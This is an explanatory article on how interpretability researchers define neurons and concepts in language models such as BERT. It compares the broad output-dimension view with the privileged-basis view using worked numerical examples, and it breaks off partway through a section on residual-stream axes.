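# What Counts as a Neuron and What Counts as a Concept in Interpretability

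## Output dimensions, activations and word groups

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what the numbers inside neural networks stand for and how the networks get from an input to an output. Researchers who work on language models often report that a particular neuron represents a particular concept. This practice is older than today's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the units of recurrent networks (an earlier design that processes text one step at a time) by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation.

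Neither "neuron" nor "concept" has a settled meaning. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), defines both broadly. A neuron is any single dimension of any component's output, and a concept is any group of words that is coherent with respect to a linguistic property. Other researchers use "neuron" only for particular places in the network, or doubt that single neurons are the right thing to study. The disagreement affects which experiments make sense. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the individual axes of a model's vectors are arbitrary, methods that read information off single neurons recover no more than they would from random directions.

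Comparing these positions requires neutral terms. An *output dimension* is one entry in the vector that a network component produces, whether or not anyone would call it a neuron. Its *activation* is its value for a particular piece of text. A *word group* is a set of words, or of occurrences of words, that share a linguistic property, such as being a past-tense verb.

### Where a transformer's vectors come from

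Most current language models are transformers. The usual example in the literature on neurons is BERT-base, a transformer that Google researchers released in 2018. It is tiny by present standards, but its parts are standard and their sizes are easy to remember.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. The model then gives each token a vector, an ordered list of 768 numbers. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input passages it belongs to.

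Twelve layers then revise the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward block), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each one computes something new from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. If h(ℓ) stands for the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) for its state halfway through the layer, then:

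h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The output of any layer is therefore the starting vectors plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. (These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues also omit for simplicity.)

The residual stream is the first place a researcher can read off numbers. In most papers, a "layer's output" or "hidden state" means the stream after that layer, which in BERT-base has 768 numbers per token.

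Attention layers are a second place to look for neurons. Each attention layer in BERT-base has 12 heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to every token in the text, computes a "value" vector of 64 numbers for each, and takes the weighted sum of these vectors. Another matrix expands this sum from 64 to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream. "The output of a head" can therefore mean the vector before or after the expansion. Sajjad and colleagues use the shorter vector, counting 64 neurons per head.

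The MLP has two more places, one in its interior and one at its exit. Its computation is

MLP(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function. W₁ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072. The function σ then acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately; in BERT it is a smooth curve called GELU, as *MosaicBERT* (2023), a later redesign of the model, records. What comes out of σ are the *MLP activations*. W₂ then compresses them back to 768 numbers, the *MLP output*, which joins the stream.

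| Where the numbers are read | Per token, per layer | Over all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (layer output) | 768 | 9,216 |
| Attention heads, before the expansion | 12 heads × 64 = 768 | 9,216 |
| MLP activations | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| MLP output | 768 | 9,216 |

The number of neurons in BERT-base depends on what one counts as a neuron. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) count 9,984. They read the residual stream and include the starting vectors as a thirteenth layer, which gives 13 layers of 768 dimensions each. A researcher who counted only MLP activations as neurons would get 36,864, and the two lists would have no members in common.

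Larger models keep roughly these proportions. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many activations as the stream has dimensions. The stream ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Newer designs have changed the components internally (Llama 3, for instance, uses an MLP with an extra gating step), but researchers can still read the same four places.

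### One dimension across a corpus

A single activation reveals little about what an output dimension responds to, so researchers run a body of text through the model and record the dimension's value at every word. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) write z(n, w) for the activation of neuron n on word w. The values for all dimensions form a grid with a row for each word in the corpus and a column for each dimension, so 10,000 words and one BERT-base layer give 10,000 rows and 768 columns. Each row is one word's vector, and each column is one dimension's list of activations, which de Varda and colleagues call its "response profile". Most work on individual neurons analyzes these columns.

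Each row represents one occurrence of a word rather than the word in general. BERT attends to the words on both sides, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan", and the same dimension may be high in one sentence and low in the other.

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the model produces one vector per piece, but the linguistic label belongs to the whole word, so researchers have to choose how to get one vector per word. The common solution is to average the vectors of the pieces. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) do this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, which gives each word one vector of 768 numbers per layer, and de Varda and colleagues do the same when they study single words. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) describes two options, averaging the pieces or using the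 last one, and Durrani and colleagues use the last piece. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), which studies LLaMA-3-8B with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions), uses the first piece because averaging may dilute the activations that carry the word's category.

Whether a dimension appears to respond to a word at all can depend on this choice. Suppose a tokenizer splits "yodelled" into "yodel" and "led", and a dimension has the value 0 on the first piece and 3 on the second. The word's activation is then 0 if we take the first piece, 1.5 if we take the average and 3 if we take the last piece. Taking the first piece is a particular problem in models like LLaMA, where each piece can attend only to itself and earlier pieces, so the vector for "yodel" cannot contain information from the ending that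 follows it.

For properties of whole sentences, researchers average over all the tokens in the sentence or use the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every input. De Varda and colleagues drop the first token of each sentence, and the last one when it is punctuation or a special token, because in most of their models these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results.

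Researchers do three main things with such records. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. In an *intervention*, the researcher replaces some activations with other values, runs the rest of the computation as usual, and looks at what changes in the output. An *ablation* is an intervention that sets the activations to zero or another fixed value.

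### Matching a dimension to a word group

A word group can also be written as a column, with a 1 for every word in the group and a 0 for every other word. Fan and colleagues give the example of a group labelled "country names", but the members they list are the cities Rome, Paris, London and New York, which suggests that a label can be an imprecise description of its group. One word usually belongs to many groups. In Sajjad and colleagues' example sentence, "receives" is a word with the suffix "-s", a third-person present-tense verb and the beginning of a verb phrase.

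The simplest way to compare a list of activations with a column of ones and zeros is to turn the activations into ones and zeros too. A dimension *fires* on a word if its activation is above a chosen threshold. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe two ways to choose the threshold, following NetDissect, a procedure Bau and colleagues developed for image models. If the network's nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, any activation above 0 counts as firing. Otherwise, each neuron's threshold is a fixed percentile of its own activations. For an image classifier, Mu and Andreas chose the percentile so that each neuron fired on 0.5 per cent of the inputs.

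That leaves two sets of words, those on which the dimension fires and those in the group. Their *intersection-over-union* (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number of words in either:

IoU = (words in both sets) / (words in at least one of them)

The score runs from 0, when the sets share no words, to 1, when they are identical. It falls when the dimension fails to fire on a word in the group or fires on a word outside it, so a dimension that fired on every word in the corpus would score low for any small group.

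### Eight words and two dimensions

A small example shows how output dimensions, activations and word groups are related. It gives the activations on eight words for two output dimensions, *a* and *b*, of one component. The numbers are invented and much tidier than any real model's.

| Word | *a* | *b* | Does *a* fire (threshold 1)? | Past-tense verb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
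| jumped | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| asked | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| walk | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| jump | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| table | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| river | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| cat | 0 | 2 | no | no |

Plotted as points (*a*, *b*), the eight words occupy only three positions. The past-tense verbs are at (2, 0), the nouns are at (0, 2), and the two base forms are at the origin.

With a threshold of 1, dimension *a* fires only on "walked", "jumped" and "asked". These are exactly the past-tense verbs, so the intersection and the union each contain three words, and the IoU is 3/3 = 1. The group of all verbs also contains "walk" and "jump", which dimension *a* does not fire on, so its IoU with that group is 3/5 = 0.6. If it also fired on "table", its IoU with the past-tense verbs would drop to 3/4. Dimension *b* has an IoU of 1 with the nouns.

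Real scores are much lower. In the image classifier that Mu and Andreas examined, the best single label for each neuron had an IoU of 0.059 on average.

A threshold discards information about how strongly a dimension responds, and some methods don't use one. For a two-way distinction, Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless method ranks dimensions by the size of the difference between their average activation on the group and their average on the other words. Dimension *a* averages 2 on the past-tense verbs and 0 elsewhere, a difference of 2. Dimension *b* averages 0 on the past-tense verbs and 1.2 on the other five words, so it ranks second with a difference of 1.2. It never fires on a past-tense verb, but a high value of *b* is evidence that the word is something else.

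Probing and ablation give equally clean results. A probe could predict the past tense without error from *a* alone. Ablating *a* by setting it to zero would move "walked", "jumped" and "asked" to the origin, where "walk" and "jump" already lie, so any later computation that used only these two numbers could not distinguish "walked" from "walk".

Dimension *a* looks like a past-tense neuron by every one of these measures. But before counting anything, we read the vectors along the two axes in which the numbers happened to be stored, and we sorted the words under a heading that a person had picked. We have not justified either choice, so we still need a reason to call dimension *a* a neuron and the three verbs a concept.

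## The inclusive view: any output dimension is a neuron, any coherent word group a concept

Under Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi's definitions, dimension *a* is a neuron simply because it is one dimension of a component's output, and the past-tense verbs are a concept because they share a linguistic property.

Sajjad and colleagues include gates, cells, blocks, layers and attention heads among the components whose output dimensions count as neurons, and they give "features", "experts" and "units" as other names for neurons. How the component computes its output doesn't matter. Durrani and colleagues had already said in a 2020 footnote that one dimension is a neuron even if the vector comes from something as complex as a whole transformer block.

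They start from an information science definition of a concept as a class of objects that share certain properties. For language, they "loosely define" a concept as a coherent group of words, such as words ending in "-ed", gerunds or the names of cities. The definition is loose because they set no minimum degree of coherence and give no test for which properties count as linguistic.

A *focused neuron* is a single neuron that learns a single concept, and *group neurons* are a set of neurons that together represent a concept. Many neurons may be neither, since on this view an output dimension is a neuron even if its activations match no word group.

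### One word in several concepts

Sajjad and colleagues illustrate concepts with the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", which they label in several ways at once. Three of the labellings look like this, with the tags spelled out:

| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Place in phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | person | begins a noun phrase |
| receives | third-person present verb | present-tense event | begins a verb phrase |
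| Netanyahu | proper noun | person | begins a noun phrase |
| in | preposition | relation | begins a prepositional phrase |
| the | determiner | definite | begins a noun phrase |
| capital | common noun | relation | continues a noun phrase |
| of | preposition | relation | begins a prepositional phrase |
| USA | proper noun | place | begins a noun phrase |

"Obama" belongs with "Netanyahu" and "USA" as a proper noun, with only "Netanyahu" as a person, and with "the" as the first word of a noun phrase. These groups partly overlap. For example, "capital" has the same semantic tag as the two prepositions but is a different part of speech.

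A fourth labelling comes from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory of syntax in which each word is tagged by what it combines with. It tags "in" and "of" differently, unlike the other three labellings. Here "in" combines with a noun phrase to form a prepositional phrase that the verb requires, while "of" attaches one noun phrase to another.

A neuron that fires on "Obama", "Netanyahu" and "USA" therefore matches two concepts perfectly in this sentence: proper nouns, and words that CCG treats as complete noun phrases. A larger corpus would separate them, because a pronoun such as "she" is a complete noun phrase but not a proper noun. When groups overlap like this, there are usually several candidates for what a neuron represents, and the survey's formal tasks allow for that.

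### Three tasks

All the tasks treat a neuron as a column of activations over a corpus. One task is to rank neurons by how strongly they are associated with a given concept. In the earlier eight-word example, the ranking for the past tense is *a*, then *b*. Another task is to list the concepts a given neuron represents. The list for *a* would have past-tense verbs at the top (IoU of 1) and all verbs below them (0.6).

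The remaining task is to find which neurons in a set encode similar knowledge, which requires no labels. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) compute the correlation *r* between every two columns and treat 1 − |*r*| as the distance between the neurons. In the eight-word example, *a* and *b* have a correlation of −0.6 and so a distance of 0.4. Because of the absolute value, two neurons that move in opposite directions count as similar, which makes sense since either one helps to predict the other. *a* and *b* would land in the same cluster with a cut-off of 0.7 but not with one of 0.3. Dalvi and colleagues use both values for different purposes.

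### What researchers had found in single units

Most of the well-known findings about single units predate the survey and come from recurrent networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual memory cells. One cell started each line high and fell with every character until the line break, so it counted line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training carried error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise.

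The evidence for these cells is a set of coloured passages, and later accounts have been imprecise about what the passages show. The model read characters, and its line counter restarted at line breaks, regardless of where sentences ended. Sajjad and colleagues nevertheless describe the counter as a neuron for a word's position in the sentence.

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, looked for units with a theme. Their network processed image captions through two recurrent pathways, one trained to predict features of the picture and the other to predict the next word. For each unit, they read the 20 stretches of text that activated it most. In the picture pathway, they found a unit for home electronics (laptops, cables, camera parts), one for salads and other food, and one for teddy bears. Some units in the next-word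 pathway responded to constructions instead, such as a vehicle followed by a verb of travel ("other cars driving"). A statistical comparison of the pathways also found that the next-word units had a relatively stronger association with grammatical patterns.

Reading only the contexts that activate a unit most can make it look narrower than it is. Sajjad and colleagues cite Poerner, Roth and Schütze, who generated new sentences to increase the activation of a supposed "horse racing" neuron and found that it responded to racing in general.

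In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a single unit that tracked sentiment. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte at a time, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. When they fitted a classifier to the network's final state, one unit stood out. Its values on film reviews formed two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

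Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At a positive value, the network produced favourable reviews, and at a negative value it produced mostly unfavourable ones, with some positive sentences mixed in. There is therefore stronger evidence for the sentiment unit than for the electronics or quotation units, because its value affected the text the network generated as well as correlating with the sentiment of its input.

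The survey's definition of a neuron covers all of these units. Its definition of a concept as a coherent group of words is a poorer fit for what they represent, since sentiment is a property of a whole review and line position describes a place on the page.

### The case for broad definitions

The inclusive definition lets researchers use the same tools to study a memory cell in one of these networks and a dimension of BERT's layer output, though the two have little in common mechanically. Durrani and colleagues compared ELMo, a recurrent model with three layers of 1,024 dimensions, with three transformers, including BERT. For each model, they trained a probe on all the neurons, ranked them by their weight in the probe, and then retrained it on just enough top-ranked neurons to bring its accuracy within half a percentage point of the original.

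| | Total neurons | Needed for part-of-speech tags | Accuracy (all neurons) | Needed for CCG tags | Accuracy (all neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 3,072 | 368 | 96.22% (96.48%) | 1,014 | 90.95% (91.19%) |
| BERT | 9,984 | 400 | 95.86% (96.04%) | 1,500 | 92.36% (92.16%) |

BERT has over three times as many neurons as ELMo, but the probes needed a similar number from each model to predict parts of speech. This comparison would be impossible if "neuron" meant only an MLP activation, because ELMo's recurrent layers have no transformer-style MLP.

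The definition also leaves open how networks store concepts, which is what researchers wanted to find out. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, examined recurrent translation and language models with a probe designed to pick up both single neurons and correlated sets of them. They found that closed word classes such as determiners and coordinating conjunctions, to which a language rarely adds words, depended on few neurons, while open classes such as verbs were spread over many more. If a neuron had to represent exactly one concept to count as one, the finding about open classes would have been impossible to state.

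The probe for English parts of speech scored 93.5 per cent on the translation model, against 91.6 per cent for a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. The probe may therefore have relied largely on the identity of each word. Because a closed class has few members, a handful of neurons that respond to individual words might be enough to identify it.

Shared definitions also make methods comparable. Fan and colleagues gave the same inputs to six methods for ranking neurons, including Probeless, the IoU score and several probes. The inputs were a set of neurons, a word group, and all the other words in the corpus. The best-performing methods shared more than 60 per cent of their top neurons, despite working on different principles. Agreement across all six was weaker. Probeless agreed most with the others, with an average IoU of 0.269 between its top neurons and theirs, compared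 with 0.021 for a random selection. The rankings are therefore far from arbitrary, but researchers who choose different methods can still find substantially different neurons for the same concept.

Perhaps the most practical argument is that linguists have already done the labelling. Durrani and colleagues took part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, CCG tags from CCGBank, phrase boundaries from a 2000 shared task and semantic tags from the Parallel Meaning Bank. Scoring 9,984 neurons against a few dozen part-of-speech tags means several hundred thousand pairs, far too many to inspect by eye, the method Kádár and colleagues used. Linguists also fixed these labels before anyone looked at the model, so a researcher cannot adjust the concept until it fits the neuron. But the model may group words in ways no linguist has labelled, as Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge.

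### The same information, counted many times

A drawback of this broad definition is the number of neurons it produces. In BERT-base, the layer outputs (9,216), head outputs (9,216) and MLP activations (36,864) make 55,296 neurons. The vectors that the attention and MLP parts add to the residual stream are also component outputs, and their 2 × 9,216 = 18,432 dimensions bring the total to 73,728.

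These are not 73,728 separate pieces of information. Because the residual stream is a running total, anyone who has the starting vectors and the additions can work out all 9,216 layer outputs by simple addition. The additions, in turn, are weighted sums of the head outputs and the MLP activations, plus constants. So 27,648 of the 73,728 neurons follow from the other 46,080 and the starting vectors by nothing more than adding and multiplying by fixed weights. (BERT also rescales the stream after each addition, which complicates the sums but does not bring in new information.)

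The layer outputs overlap most with their neighbours. Suppose that one dimension of the stream has variance *V* across a corpus, and that the next layer adds something unrelated to it with variance ε*V*. The correlation between the old and new values is then

r = 1 / √(1 + ε).

If each layer adds a tenth of the existing variance (ε = 0.1), the correlation between one layer and the next is 0.95. Under the inclusive definition, these are two neurons, but the second is nearly a copy of the first. The correlation falls with distance, and between layer 1 and layer 12, eleven steps apart, it is 1.1 to the power of −5.5, or about 0.59. The value of ε is invented, and real layers do not add unrelated amounts of constant size, but the calculation shows why we should expect near-duplicates in adjacent layers.

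Dalvi and colleagues found this pattern in their redundancy study. They recorded the activations of BERT's 9,984 neurons on about 44,000 tokens and clustered the neurons by correlation. With the stricter cut-off of 0.3, about 95 per cent of the clusters contained only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers. Whole layers also closely resembled their neighbours, though the last two differed more.

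The study is better known for its finding that 85 per cent of BERT's neurons are redundant. Dalvi and colleagues kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster, trained classifiers for a range of language tasks on those neurons, and lost no accuracy on average. The result shows that about 1,500 of the 9,984 neurons, roughly twice the width of one layer, were enough for those tasks. It does not show that the rest are duplicates, because it used the looser cut-off of 0.7, at which neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 can share a cluster. The 85 per cent figure also combines repetition between layers with similarity within a single layer, and the residual stream does not explain the latter.

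Repeated counting affects how we should read other results. Durrani and colleagues' 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging are 4 per cent of 9,984 but 52 per cent of 768. Both percentages are correct, but only the first makes the information sound highly concentrated. A concept that appears in neurons from six layers may be distributed across the network, or one layer may have written it into the stream and the next five passed it on. Ablation also becomes harder to interpret, because setting neurons in a lower layer to zero changes the neurons above them, as Durrani and colleagues point out.

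A defender of the inclusive view can reply that the trouble comes from pooling the neurons, which the definition does not require. Sajjad and colleagues explicitly allow the set under study to come from one layer or one attention head, and Fan and colleagues ran their comparison on layers 1, 6 and 12. Looking for neurons with similar knowledge is also one of the three tasks, so the programme already includes a way to find duplicates. This is a good reply to the counting problem, but the definition still gives researchers no grounds for choosing which component to study, and others have argued that only some components have axes worth calling neurons.

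### How the terms have changed in use

The inclusive definition has been easy to build into software. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) is a toolkit that works with any neural network and lets users rank neurons, display their activations, ablate them or set them to chosen values. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presents a larger, open-source library.

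The group's idea of a concept has moved further than its idea of a neuron. QCRI, the Qatari research institute where much of this work took place, now lists both neuron probing and latent concept extraction under the NeuroX name. *Latent concepts* are word groups that researchers find in the model's representations instead of taking them from a labelled corpus. One of the institute's datasets contains 39,000 such groups, labelled by ChatGPT.

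Sajjad also co-wrote *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which still defines a neuron as one component of a layer's hidden state but broadens the definition of a concept. A concept is now a "high-level semantic category" that can apply to words or to a whole input, as the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review does. Unlike the word-group definition, this one covers Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit.

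Haider and colleagues also found few signs of neurons focused on one concept. They took the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons most strongly associated with positive film reviews and the 30 per cent most strongly associated with negative ones. The two sets shared more than 60 per cent of their neurons, whereas sets chosen independently would share about 30 per cent. The ranking method may explain part of the excess, because it ranks neurons with large activations higher and so would tend to select the same ones for any concept. Still, the researchers conclude that even the neurons most associated with a concept are usually *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

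One approach assigns a concept to part of a neuron's activation range. If a neuron's activations on texts about a concept have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the concept gets the interval from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, with τ chosen by the researcher. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, middle values of neuron 1525 were associated with science and technology news, higher values with business, and lower values with world news and sport. Intervening only within such intervals damaged other concepts less than ablating whole neurons did, by up to 25 percentage points. If this holds up, an output dimension still counts as a neuron, but a whole neuron is too coarse to match with a concept.

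Other groups have applied the inclusive definition beyond language. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied it to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency records. It treated each of the 192 dimensions in each of 24 layers as a neuron, 4,608 in all, and used diagnostic codes as concepts. The method needs only neuron activations and binary concept labels, so it doesn't require text. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were both strongly associated with a particular code and selective for it.

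*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) goes further and allows a unit to be any single number that a network's input determines. This includes single neurons, which are the simplest case, as well as weighted combinations of neurons and the outputs of sparse autoencoders.

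## The restrictive view: an axis is a neuron only where the network's computation singles it out

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a *privileged basis*. A basis is a set of axes for reading a vector. A basis is privileged if something about the network sets its axes apart from all other directions, and so encourages features (the properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with them. On this view, dimension *a* in the eight-word example is a neuron only if it comes from a component with a privileged basis, however well it matches the past-tense verbs.

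Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking what a particular axis represents. Without one, there is no reason to expect an axis to be more meaningful than any other direction. They do not claim that every privileged axis has a clear meaning.

### Rotating a layer without changing the network

Suppose a network computes y = W₂W₁x, with nothing between the two matrices. Its middle vector is h = W₁x. Let R be any rotation, meaning a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Rᵀ turns them back, so RᵀR is the identity. Now replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ:

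(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x = y

For every input, the new network gives the same output as the original, but its middle vector is Rh instead of h, so each middle dimension is a mixture of the old ones. If an axis matches a word group in one version but not the other, the match depends only on how the weights are written. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, conclude that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature without affecting the output.

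The argument works for any invertible matrix M, as long as its inverse goes into the next set of weights. Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *GaugeQuant* that rotations, unlike invertible matrices in general, also leave weight decay unchanged. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights and a common part of the training objective.

An element-wise function, which acts on each number separately, blocks the argument. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. For a rotation to pass through it, ReLU(Rz) would have to equal R ReLU(z). Take a 45-degree rotation,

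a′ = (a + b)/√2, b′ = (b − a)/√2

and the vector z = (2, −2). Applying ReLU first gives (2, 0), which then rotates to (1.41, −1.41). Rotating first gives (0, −2.83), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The second route has destroyed the vector, and no later matrix can recover it. Renumbering the dimensions does pass through ReLU, so the axes are fixed but their order is not.

Brown and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze the layer, and retrained everything after it, but the later layers could not compensate. Rotating and freezing one layer after another did about as much damage as leaving those layers untrained. However, networks that started from different random weights did not converge on the same axes, so a privileged basis need not be the same across networks.

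A nonlinear function can also align features with the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress ten features into five hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. With ReLU in the hidden layer and features that were present at least half the time, each hidden dimension came to represent a single feature. When features were rarer, the network represented several in each dimension (superposition).

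That network's task did not require the hidden ReLU, which only restricted how the network could store information. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also trained a network to compute absolute values, which does require a hidden ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Given three inputs and six hidden dimensions, the network used two dimensions per input, one for positive and one for negative values.

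### The eight words after a 45-degree turn

The same 45-degree rotation shows what is at stake for matching dimensions to word groups.

| Words | (*a*, *b*) | (*a′*, *b′*) | Does *a′* fire (threshold 1)? | Does *b′* fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked, jumped, asked | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | yes | no |
| walk, jump | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | no |
| table, river, cat | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | yes | yes |

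Dimension *a* had an IoU of 1 with the past-tense verbs. Dimension *a′* fires on six words, only three of which are past-tense verbs, so its IoU is 3/6 = 0.5. It looks like a polysemantic neuron that responds to past-tense verbs and nouns. But the distances between words haven't changed, so "walked" is still 2 units from "walk" and 2.83 from "table".

The rotation affects the other methods differently. A probe that can use both numbers loses no information, because (a′ − b′)/√2 equals *a*. The Probeless ranking now puts *b′* first for the past tense, with a difference in averages of 2.26, higher than *a*'s 2 before the rotation. Ablating *a* made "walked" identical to "walk", but ablating *a′* leaves them distinct, with "walked" at (0, −1.41) and "walk" at the origin.

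Dimension *b′* still has an IoU of 1 with the nouns, so an arbitrary axis can match a word group perfectly. The match correctly describes the activations of *b′*. But if the two numbers come from a component that can rotate freely, the match is no evidence that *b′* is a unit in the network's computation.

### Which components qualify

A vector's axes are privileged if some operation acts on its entries one at a time between the matrix that writes the vector and the matrix that reads it.

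| Vector | What the network does with it | Privileged axes? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | Produces them with an element-wise function | Yes |
| Gated MLP activations | Produces them with an element-wise function and an element-wise product | Yes |
| Memory cells in a recurrent network | Multiplies each cell by its own gate | Yes |
| Residual stream | Writes and reads it through matrices | No |
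| Head outputs | Takes weighted sums, then applies a matrix | No |
| Queries and keys | Takes dot products | No, with an exception for rotary models |
| MLP outputs | Adds them to the residual stream | No |

In their 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues classify the standard transformer components by whether their axes are privileged. Those they list as privileged include tokens, attention patterns and the model's final scores for each vocabulary entry. These axes stand for vocabulary entries or positions in the text, so researchers know what they mean without running an experiment.

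A rotation of the residual stream has to cover the whole network. Every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by R and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ, with the same R throughout because the layers add their outputs together. *ARO* (2026) explains that this works exactly in modern transformers because RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained model this way, and its test loss barely changed from about 3.02.

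*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives further evidence that the orientation is a free choice. Oskin inserted fixed rotations into the residual streams of 12-layer models, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for each token, does single out one direction for each vocabulary entry. But these directions rotate with everything else, so they need not line up with the stored axes.

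Rotating a head's value vectors before taking their weighted sum gives the same result as rotating the sum, so this step doesn't single out any axis. On this view, the 64 numbers that Sajjad and colleagues count as a head's neurons are therefore not neurons.

An attention head computes how much weight each token gets from the dot products of query and key vectors. Rotating both vectors in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged, so their axes are normally arbitrary too. Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key dimensions. Bento and Seabra show that in these models, only rotations within each pair still leave the attention scores unchanged. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of independent rotation angles from 2,016 to 32. The architecture singles out the plane spanned by each pair,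 so a pair of dimensions would be a more natural unit than a single dimension.

Gated MLPs qualify twice over. Their activations are

σ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. As Bento and Seabra note, the product blocks rotation even without the nonlinear function σ. For example, (1, 0) ⊙ (0, 1) is (0, 0), but after the 45-degree rotation the two vectors are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and their product is (0.5, −0.5).

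In gated MLPs, a neuron's axis is privileged, but its sign is arbitrary. Flipping the sign of one row of W_up, along with the matching weights in the matrix that reads the activations, leaves the output unchanged but turns that neuron's positive activations negative. This matters for thresholds, because they depend on which direction counts as "firing".

Recurrent networks pass easily. In an LSTM, the best-known gated design, the memory vector c at step t is

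c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

where g is the new content, f controls how much of each old value the network keeps, and i controls how much of each new value it adds. The restrictive view therefore accepts the quotation and line-length cells that Karpathy and colleagues found, as well as Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit. Much of the classic evidence for meaningful single units comes from networks whose equations single out those units at every step.

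The view has more drastic consequences for work on transformers. The inclusive definition counts 73,728 output dimensions in BERT-base as neurons, but only half of them, the 36,864 MLP activations, qualify under the restrictive view. None of the 9,984 residual-stream dimensions that Durrani and colleagues ranked qualifies. Their probing results are still valid for dimensions, but on this view the dimensions they selected are not neurons.

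### Why training may single out residual axes anyway

The rotation argument shows that a network *could* work equally well with its residual stream in any orientation, but not that training picks an orientation at random. If training did, a typical feature would be spread across all *d* dimensions, with each holding about 1/√*d* of its length. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, that is less than 3 per cent.

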